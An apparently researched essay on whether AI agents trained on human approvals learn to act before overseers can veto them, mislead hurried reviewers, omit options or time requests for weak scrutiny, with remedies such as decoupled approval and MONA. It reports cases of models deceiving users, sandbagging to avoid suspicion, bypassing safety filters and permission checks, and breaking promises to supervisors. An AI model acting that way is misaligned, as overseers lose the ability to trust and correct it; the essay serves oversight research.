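Similarly, Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the data recorded the action the agent chose before the randomness replaced it. Whether Q-learning is safely interruptible therefore depends on which action the data records.

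Software agents' logs seem likely to record the intended action rather than the one executed. When a user refuses a command, the natural record is the command followed by a message that it didn't run. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a related design, a system for running personal AI agents in which the user's answer to an agent's question comes back as if it were the result of a tool. An algorithm that learned from such records would treat the user like any other part of the environment. Recording the executed action can also be impossible, because an overseer who shuts the agent down does something that isn't on the agent's list of actions.

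### What this means for language-model agents

Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make outputs more likely when they led to higher reward. Little theory covers how these methods respond to overrides. Leike and colleagues expected policy gradients not to be safely interruptible, and their A2C agent did press the button that disabled interruptions.

In one extra experiment, Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with an overseer whose rule favored actions to which the policy assigned low probability. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms and earned the least reward. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

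A typical language-model setup is easier to analyze than that experiment. Training credits the text that the model wrote, which is its intended action, and the overseer's answer arrives as new input. Policy-gradient training then pushes toward whatever earns more on average, with the effect of every veto included. If the payment agent chooses the instant transfer with probability p, its average reward is

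0.79p + 0.74(1 − p).

This average grows with p, so training makes instant transfers more common. If the employee never cancelled, the average would be 0.90p + 1(1 − p), which falls as p grows, so training would make instant transfers rarer. In this model, policy-gradient training therefore teaches preemptive action.

Deleting the canceled payments from the training data may not avoid the problem. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce a bias of its own. In the simplest policy-gradient method, deleting the canceled payments doesn't even change the incentive, because a run with a reward of 0 already has no effect on the policy.

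A real agent can learn this only if its training includes vetoes with realistic delays and it sometimes tries the faster course. It also needs enough examples to distinguish the difference in reward from chance. With the numbers above, that takes roughly 400 payments of each kind, which is easy in a simulation but tedious for one employee. A product that learns from thousands of users, as Cursor's does, could collect that many decisions quickly.

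Human feedback can also teach an agent not to avoid interruption. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained an agent on mazes with policy gradients, then gave it preference judgments in the off-switch gridworld in place of the usual reward. After 50 judgments, it didn't press the button in any of 100 trials. However, the judgments came from a program written on the assumption that no human judge would ever favor avoiding an interruption. A hurried person who looks only at whether the agent reached the goal might well favor a run in which it pressed the button.

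Many language-model agents have little opportunity to act before a human can stop them. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, explain that these agents normally work in turns, in which they read, think, issue a command, and wait for the result. An agent gains nothing from speed at an approval gate, and SemaClaw's software can hold a command for any length of time. Of the categories of permission mechanism surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, however, only approval at the moment of action pauses the agent for a human decision.

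In a veto arrangement, an agent can try to act before a person stops it. Joining its commands into one script gives the person fewer chances to step in, but programmers often do this for convenience, so the habit alone doesn't show that the agent is trying to avoid a veto. Yakushev and colleagues also describe newer designs that take in information while they think or act, and coding tools that let users redirect an agent in the middle of a task. Such designs could make an agent more responsive to a late "stop". They also let the agent keep acting while the overseer decides, which a turn-based agent at an approval gate cannot do.

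### The drone that attacked its operator

The most famous example of an agent attacking its overseer comes from a simulation that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of his talk described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human made the final decision on each strike. In this account, the drone killed the operator after the operator refused some of the strikes. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the refusals.

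The story spread around the world within days. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that the description was a misstatement and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment, but that the outcome was still plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence about what any drone has learned. Its plot also makes sense only if the drone could strike unless the operator objected, a detail that most retellings omit. If the drone had needed a "yes" before each strike, as at an approval gate, killing the operator or cutting the link would have blocked every later strike. In the off-switch gridworld, by contrast, the researchers trained actual agents, and the A2C agent learned to disable the mechanism that could stop it.

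### What developers report

Better evidence about current agents comes from the *system cards* and announcements that AI companies publish with new models. These documents report how often an agent acted without permission or exceeded the permission it had.

The largest contrast is in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement. OpenAI built a test, based on an earlier incident involving the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Neither figure estimates how often this happens in everyday use, because the test deliberately uses situations in which a model may fail if it stays within bounds.

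OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorized transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings.

The system card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect behavior that is harder to spot, although OpenAI judges overall that the model is better aligned. The company cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

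Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), but a long session can contain hundreds of completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include such a case.

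The broken permission checks are the closest these reports come to approval latency. A broken check may never return a result, which for the agent is much like an overseer who never replies. But Anthropic's figure combines several kinds of behavior, so we can't tell from it how often an unanswered request was the cause. The company says that the model was trying to complete the user's task and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own, and that monitoring found no long-term evasion of oversight.

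The same model's failure rate can vary greatly between tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a total failure rate of 0.8% in one test, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. In another test, set in Claude Code, testers wrote the beginning of the model's output. Mythos Preview then behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. A model is much more likely to continue a destructive action when it appears to have already begun it.

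Later cards describe milder versions of the same problem. *Claude Fable 5*, a repost of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next card, one of Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses is that it accepts claims of authorization it can't verify. An agent with that weakness may act on someone's word that it has permission, no matter how quickly the real overseer answers.

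These reports show that capable agents sometimes act without permission, usually to finish what a user asked for. That is consistent with training that rewards finished tasks. In the payment example, which uses the same kind of reward, a veto lowers the agent's reward. None of the reported cases shows an agent choosing a faster course to finish before a person could react.

### Whether anyone has varied the delay

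None of this evidence comes from varying the overseer's speed and measuring what the agent learns. In the off-switch gridworld, each interruption is decided instantly and at random. Langlois and Everitt's supervisor finishes its simulation before the agent can move. The system cards compare models and test settings. The claim that slow overseers teach agents to hurry is therefore a prediction from theory, supported by experiments on a related behavior.

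Companies may soon have some of the measurements they would need to tell whether agents learn to act before a human can stop them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms record approval latency for agents that need a person's permission. For more autonomous agents, it recommends measuring how long a person takes to gain competent control and how many actions the agent takes in the meantime. Firms could use these figures to see how much an agent does during a delay, but not whether delays in training had taught it to do more.

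The payment example suggests an experiment that could test whether an agent has learned to act before a human can stop it or is only impatient. Researchers would train copies of one agent with a simulated employee whose average reaction time is 2 seconds, 10 seconds, 60 seconds or ten minutes, set the fee for instant transfers at 10%, and then test all the copies in identical situations. An agent that had learned to act before the employee could stop it would pay the fee only after training with the 10-second employee, whereas an agent that was only impatient would make the same choice in all four groups. Researchers could also run the experiment twice with Q-learning, logging intended actions in one run and executed actions in the other, to test whether this choice matters as much in practice as in the calculation.

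## Whether agents learn to shape the choices their overseers face

An agent that gives its overseer plenty of time can still influence the decision. Suppose the invoice-paying agent now works behind an approval gate. It can't act before approval, but it writes the request, decides which alternatives to list, and may decide when to send the request.

This kind of influence is often useful. If the agent learns to attach the purchase order, the employee will approve more payments because they can see that the payments are legitimate. It is harmful when the agent gets bad payments approved, but a rising approval rate alone doesn't show whether that is happening.

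An agent will learn to shape its overseers' choices in harmful ways if training rewards approval, if some requests win approval for bad actions, and if the agent makes such requests often enough during training for them to be reinforced. There is much more evidence that agents learn to do this through what they tell people than through which options they offer or when they ask for approval.

### What the overseer is told

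Developers often reward a model when a person, or a program that imitates people's ratings, judges its work to be good. People with little time judge partly by how convincing an explanation sounds. Language models vary their wording from one attempt to the next, so training can reinforce the more convincing explanations, including wrong ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the result on real evaluators. They trained small models either to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answers, or to write programs for difficult coding problems. Rewards came from automated stand-ins for human judgment. One imitated people's ratings of answers and arguments, and another imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. A program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests, because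 reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

| Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Mistaken judgments overall, before and after training |
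|---|---|---|
| Questions: imitated ratings of arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions: imitated general preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its error was easier to find.

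Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, and the ratings of arguments they used came from people who had none. Their experiment therefore shows that training can make a model better at convincing people who are in a hurry, but not that hurried ratings cause this.

A later ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the question-answering results. It reports that the reward models never received the passages, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. The model being trained received shortened passages, and the missing text made the question unanswerable in about 86% to 88% of cases. In the critique's repeat of the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

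With full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the critics shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore only part of the explanation. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short. The original researchers told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately to make the design realistic.

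The repeated training suggests that a model is less likely to learn empty persuasion when it can earn the reward by being right. Hurried approval can make being right a less reliable way to earn that reward. An employee who reads the agent's summary but never opens the invoice is much like a reward model that never saw the passage. The comparison is imperfect because the agent can usually read the invoice, so it could still learn to be right.

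The critics agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say the problem has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had earlier helped lead a study of such training, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

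The models also learned whom to mislead. In simulated therapy conversations, some users gave good ratings to advice that encouraged drug use or violence. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to advise the others properly. It told the two groups apart by details in their background. Some of these details implied that a user was gullible, but the model learned the same distinction without that clue. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

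An agent trained on decisions from several employees could similarly learn which of them open the invoices. This is an extrapolation, because Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users and chose situations where they expected harm. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

### A grader separate from the overseer

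An agent may mislead someone other than the person whose judgment it was trained on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that came from different stages of reinforcement learning and had no safety training. An automated grader, rather than a person, had scored the model's work.

To test whether the model's behavior depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. In another's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish its coding task.

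| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. When the model believed that the grader valued honesty, the later version broke fewer promises than the early one, which helps to rule out that it was less honest in general.

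An overseer could be in the same position as the supervisor. If a separate grader rewards finished tasks, an agent may learn to say whatever gets the overseer to let it proceed, even though the overseer's approvals play no part in training. This evidence comes from one training run and short programming tasks, and the promise was part of a test rather than a live approval system.

The best-known experiment with human evaluators is weaker than it first appeared, but since 2024 evidence that models learn to produce misleading content has come from a major company's own training run, not only from small models in specially built settings. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".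 This was an attempt to shape a possible inspector's choice, but one case isn't enough to show what in training produced it.

### Which options the overseer sees

An agent might also win approval by leaving out the option the overseer would prefer. Suppose an invoice looks too high, and the payment agent offers "pay now" and "pay on Friday" but not "ask the supplier to explain". Training will favor the shorter list if it rewards completed payments, the agent sometimes happens to omit that last option, and a busy employee chooses from the list without thinking of other options.

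Economists have studied why someone with the power to decide might accept what a subordinate puts forward. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may overrule it. The superior learns what the available projects are worth with probability E and then picks the best one. Otherwise, the superior approves the proposal, because picking another project blindly could be much worse. If the subordinate learns what the projects are worth with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability

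(1 − E) × e.

If e is 0.8, a superior who is informed 70% of the time leaves the subordinate in control of 24% of decisions. If the superior takes on more subordinates and is then informed only 10% of the time, that share rises to 72%, even though the superior still has the same right to overrule.

Approving proposals without checking them can be sensible in this model if the two sides' interests overlap enough. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm should overload its superiors somewhat, because subordinates put less effort into finding good proposals when they expect to be overruled. It is unclear whether software agents would also put in more effort if they expected to be overruled less often.

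Urgency has a similar effect to overload. In another version of the model, the superior starts investigating when the proposal arrives, and the project earns money only until a deadline, so each minute of checking loses a minute of earnings. Suppose the superior needs 10 minutes on average to learn which project is best, with the same chance of finding out in every minute, and the subordinate's proposals are on average half as valuable as the best project. Without discounting, the superior should investigate until 10 minutes remain before the deadline and then approve the proposal.

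| Time left when the proposal arrives | Longest worthwhile investigation | Chance that a bad proposal gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 0.7% |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 14% |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 61% |
| 10 minutes or less | None | 100% |

A superior who trusts a subordinate should also investigate for less time. If the subordinate's proposals are on average 80% as valuable as the best project, the superior should stop checking when 40 minutes remain. A bad proposal made with an hour left then has a 14% chance of getting through, instead of 0.7%. A reliable agent could benefit from the same kind of trust, even without automation bias.

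The model also predicts when a subordinate will withhold information that would make checking easier. A better-informed superior overrules more often. Helping the superior therefore pays only if

β > e,

where β is the share of the subordinate's greatest possible benefit that the superior's favorite project provides on average. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.8, the subordinate does better by keeping quiet. If the subordinate had the right to decide, it would lose nothing by informing the superior. So when their interests differ enough, an approval gate can reduce how much the overseer hears.

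Aghion and Tirole describe people who calculate their own interests, so their results don't show what a trained agent will do. Some experimental evidence suggests that training can narrow a person's choices. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a filter removed harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users could still ask for the booking, but the assistant had made that option less attractive without disclosing why.

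Cursor used to discard training examples in which its coding model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures. Composer was being trained on real users' responses, but it exploited a rule for selecting data rather than a person's limited attention.

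The agent did not draw up a list of options for an overseer in either case. A direct test would give an agent several acceptable plans, let it decide which to show the overseer, and check whether it left out plans that overseers preferred but that earned it less reward.

### When the request arrives

The argument about timing applies only if the overseer's scrutiny varies and the agent can detect the variation and delay a request. For example, an employee might judge payments like the earlier careful overseer in a quiet hour and like the hurried one in a rush. If each approval gives the agent a reward of 1, requesting a bad payment earns the agent an average reward of 0.20 in the quiet hour and 0.80 in the rush, while requesting a good payment earns 0.95 at either time.

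The incentive to wait for the rush is much stronger for an agent that can recognize which of its payments are bad. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, such an agent would gain by holding a bad payment for up to 138 minutes to reach the rush, but would lose by holding a good one at all. If 10% of payments are bad and the agent can't tell which, waiting raises the average reward only from 0.875 to 0.935, which justifies a delay of less than seven minutes.

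Aghion and Tirole raise the same question about people but leave a formal answer to others. They suggest that a subordinate might delay a proposal that the superior would dislike, since less time would remain to investigate it, but would have no reason to delay one that suits them both. Lateness could then be evidence that a proposal is bad. In the example with 15 minutes left, suppose lateness makes the superior suspect that a proposal is worth only 20% as much as the best project. The superior should then investigate for 12.5 minutes instead of 5, and the chance that a bad proposal gets through falls from 61% to 29%. An overseer can use this evidence only if they know when the request could first have been sent.

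No published experiment appears to have let an agent learn when to request approval and then tested whether it chose moments of weaker scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues mention timing as one possible way for an agent to keep problems from an overseer's attention.

The closest real system is Cursor's Tab, which decides whether to show a suggestion each time a developer types or moves the cursor. Cursor says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues report that after one round of training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. By those figures, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the reduction was in suggestions that developers didn't accept.

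Tab learned from real developers when to show a suggestion and when to stay silent. It probably did so by getting better at predicting which suggestions were useful. The published figures can't show whether it also learned to offer weak suggestions when developers were tired, because they don't distinguish good accepted suggestions from bad ones.

### How tired approval could reinforce itself

Mitchell and colleagues worry that retraining on tired overseers' approvals could reinforce confident plans that are easy to skim. An agent wouldn't need to recognize fatigue for this to happen. It could also become a feedback loop, because overseers think less about such plans and so make even worse decisions, which are then used for training too.

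The size of the effect depends on how much each drop in the overseer's catch rate leads to a further drop in the next round of training. In an invented example, fatigue lowers the share of bad plans that an overseer catches by 10 percentage points. Training on the resulting approvals lowers it by another 5 points, the next round lowers it by 2.5, and so on, so the total decline levels off near 20 points. If every round caused as large a drop as the one before, the decline would continue until the overseer caught nothing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to reality.

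Each part of the loop has some support. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, although different people faced the early and late commands. Cursor trains on users' responses. Experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues indicate that imperfect ratings can reinforce misleading answers. The last part, in which an agent's smoother output makes people less careful in later decisions, has less support. Wen's evaluators made more mistakes with the trained models but worked just as hard.

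Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows more signs of fatigue. That would detect a change in style, but not whether the change makes mistakes harder to find, since a short, clear plan can also help a tired person find them. To measure that, developers would need to include some plans with known faults and count how many the user catches.

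### Agents that do not train on approvals

The loop can't operate if approvals never reach training, and Behdin and colleagues noted that most deployed agents trained by reinforcement learning have fixed policies. This is a strong objection to treating the loop as a general account of AI agents.

Developers can still reinforce approval without using it as a reward. Cursor compared versions of Composer on live users and reported that the improved version drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If a company repeatedly releases whichever version users complain about least, it may select for agents that hide their mistakes well. This selection would work more slowly than direct training, and only if some versions already hid mistakes better than others.

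The objection is much stronger against the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe than against choice shaping in general. They point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and they worry that this leaves people less room to correct mistakes. Such training also keeps tired overseers' approvals out of the data, which would break the loop. But the o3 experiment suggests that an agent trained by an automated grader can still learn to deceive a supervisor.

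### Agents that are also rewarded for outcomes

Persuasion pays less if the agent is penalized when an approved action turns out badly. Suppose approval earns 1 point and a bad action loses 2 points if someone later discovers the problem. With a probability d of discovery, an approved bad action is worth

1 − 2d.

If people discover 90% of bad payments, getting one approved is worth −0.8 on average, so the agent does better when the employee refuses it. If they discover only 10%, approval is worth +0.8, and the agent still gains by persuading the employee. Training would then discourage the mistakes that people notice later but leave the agent with an incentive to hide the others.

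Companies have reasons to measure more than approval. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimized its coding assistant Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to optimize for how much accepted code developers kept. Cursor similarly tracks whether Composer's edits remain in a project. Both measures catch code that people accept and soon delete, but they can miss a security flaw that nobody notices, because the flawed code stays in the project.

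Wen and colleagues based the reward for programs on a measured outcome, whether each program passed two tests. The model learned to pass simple tests, while its remaining errors became harder for people to find. Models rewarded for full correctness misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. An outcome measure can therefore remove much of the incentive to persuade, but only if it detects the errors that the overseer would miss.

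Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main reason models come to follow their graders, because predicting what the grader will reward works well under almost any scoring rule. Their single training run can't distinguish this explanation from others. If they are right, adding an outcome measure changes what the agent tries to achieve without necessarily making it more honest with its overseer.

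As Cursor's agents take on tasks that last several hours, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Users who run the finished program may well catch faults that were invisible in one edit, but those who read only the agent's report will be approving several hours of work without checking it themselves.

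## Training methods and approval rules that change the incentive

Measuring outcomes reduces what an agent can gain from a tired overseer's approval, but only for mistakes that someone later finds. Besides using algorithms that ignore overrides, developers can change how approval affects the reward, and operators can change the rules for giving permission. Most of these remedies weaken one incentive and leave others unchanged, and some create a new one.

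### Rating an action the agent did not take

Suppose the invoice-paying agent can flood an employee with messages, and the flood makes the employee rate whatever comes next more generously. Training on those ratings would reward the flood, because it raises its own rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to break this link. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and the overseer rates the other, k. Training then updates the policy's parameters θ:

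θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s),

where s is the situation, d is the rating as the agent receives it, α sets the size of the update, and the last term is the direction that makes k more likely. Ordinary training on approval uses the same formula with k = a.

Suppose an honest request deserves a rating of 1, while a flood deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next rating. With ordinary training, the flood gets 5 and the honest request gets 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent floods half the time, the extra 5 points are added equally often whichever action the employee is rating, which raises both average ratings by 2.5. The honest request then averages 3.5 and the flood 2.5, so the honest request keeps its 1-point advantage.

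The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, but hurry raises some ratings more than others. In the earlier example, a hurried overseer approved 80% of wrong actions instead of 20%, but still approved 95% of right ones. If the agent causes hurry half the time, right actions get an average rating of 0.95 under decoupled approval, and wrong ones get 0.50. Training still favors right actions, but less strongly than it would without hurry. A misleading description of the rated action raises only that action's rating, so decoupling doesn't protect against this kind of choice shaping.

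Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The approval rows below are for policy-gradient training:

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
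| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward it couldn't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents trained with decoupled approval achieved about 7% less return than an agent with a secure reward. Most of the drop in tampering came with the switch to approval, which the agents maximized one step at a time. Using a trained detector to penalize tampering failed, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

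A neural network trained on the true reward supplied the approvals, so fatigue didn't affect them. A human overseer would have to judge actions that the agent hadn't carried out and predict their consequences. A slow answer wouldn't delay the agent, but the agent's actual action goes ahead unrated, so decoupled approval isn't an approval gate.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

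Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that pay off several steps later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count, as if the discount factor were 0. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

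In the payment example, the instant transfer earned the agent slightly more reward on average because the employee had less time to cancel it. Under MONA, the agent's reward for choosing a transfer consists only of the immediate reward and the overseer's forecast. An employee who sees no point in paying a fee to shorten the veto window would rate the ordinary transfer higher. Later cancellations would not change the agent's score for that choice, so it would have no reason to avoid them. It would also have no reason to wear an overseer down now to win easier approvals later. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by making a single request misleading.

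"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code.

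In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model revealed the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

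In the third setting, a small grid, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates for a neural-network version, using the original study's released data. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

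The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert players. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

The protection also depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model would make, the agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy. Late approvals are therefore risky as training data when the overseer may already know how the action turned out, because approval then starts to work like an ordinary reward for outcomes. Spending a week on a forecast is fine, and Farquhar and colleagues even suggest commissioning research projects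 to produce one.

Batching causes a similar problem, because MONA only prevents tricks that span several steps. If the overseer judges 20 actions together, they count as one step, and a trick spread over them can earn approval.

Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The trials ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

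### Leaving waiting time out of the discount

Neither method was designed for an agent that avoids asking for permission because the answer takes too long. When actions vary in length, designers normally multiply the value of later rewards by γᵗ, where t is the time the action took, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving* (2020) explains. An hour spent waiting for permission then reduces that value as much as an hour of work does.

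White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount factor differ between steps:

G = R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + …

White doesn't discuss permission, but a designer could use this formula to set γ to 1 while a request is pending and 0.99 otherwise. This would remove the 56-second limit on waiting in the earlier example.

The designer would also have to remove any penalty for each second of waiting and represent real deadlines separately. An agent that does other work while it waits could gain by keeping a request open. If it earns 1 point a second, 100 seconds of work is worth 63 points with normal discounting but 100 if a pending request switches discounting off. Undiscounted waiting also doesn't remove the incentive to act preemptively, because an instant payment is still less likely to be cancelled.

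The loss in performance is unknown, because no published experiment has trained agents this way with a human overseer. In a related experiment, *Let it Cook* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on undiscounted rewards to wait whenever waiting would not hurt their performance on the task, for example while soup cooked. In some tasks the agents waited for more than half the time without doing worse. But their training gave the task strict priority over waiting, so an agent like this would wait for a person only if the delay did not hurt its performance. It also observes nothing while it waits, so it would miss a "stop" until its timer ran out.

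*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a different approach by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in gridworlds to be neutral about how long an episode lasts. A neutral agent makes every available length equally likely, so if there are two possible lengths and a button delays shutdown, it still presses the button half the time. The trained agents showed almost no preference between lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each one.

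### What silence means

Approval rules can also change what an agent gains from a slow overseer. If silence means refusal, the agent gains nothing by sending a bad request when the overseer is busy or away. However, the rule also blocks good actions when the overseer doesn't answer in time. If an overseer answers 80% of requests in time, a fifth of the good ones are blocked because of lateness alone.

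Suppose an action is right with probability p, a right action gains G, and a wrong one loses L. For each unanswered request, refusing is better than proceeding when

(1 − p) × L > p × G.

If 90% of an agent's actions are right, not acting is the better default only when a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. That is plausible for deleting a database but not for renaming a file, so a single default will suit some actions badly.

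Refusing approval may also leave a job half done. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that agents working without approval have a tested safe state to fall back on, with ways to halt, limit the damage, preserve data and undo changes. An agent that must wait for approval needs something similar if a refusal can stop it partway through a task, such as moving a company's records.

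For agents that learn, the log should record a timeout as "no answer" rather than "refused". Otherwise training will penalize good actions because the overseer was unavailable, and the agent may look for ways to avoid the approval step.

### Permission in advance

An overseer can also authorize actions before the agent starts, by setting limits on time, place and target. The agent doesn't have to wait for approval within those limits, so it gains nothing by rushing or by choosing when to ask. But it still gains by making its actions fit the limits. For example, an agent that may spend up to $500 without asking could split a $900 payment in two. *Agent Reliability Profiles* lists protections that include caps on the rate of transactions and credentials that expire after a set time.

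In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules blocked less overreach than people who decided on each action. This is weak evidence against permission in advance, because most of the rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "allow" and "never" rules settled 46 unwanted actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). That is slightly better than the 59.6% blocked by people who decided every time, although cautious people probably chose "never" more often.

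The limits can be too crude. In Yan's study, "spend money" covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they didn't. Software also has to recognize which actions a limit covers. Yan built a classifier to do this, and in a simulation of "never" rules it let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others.

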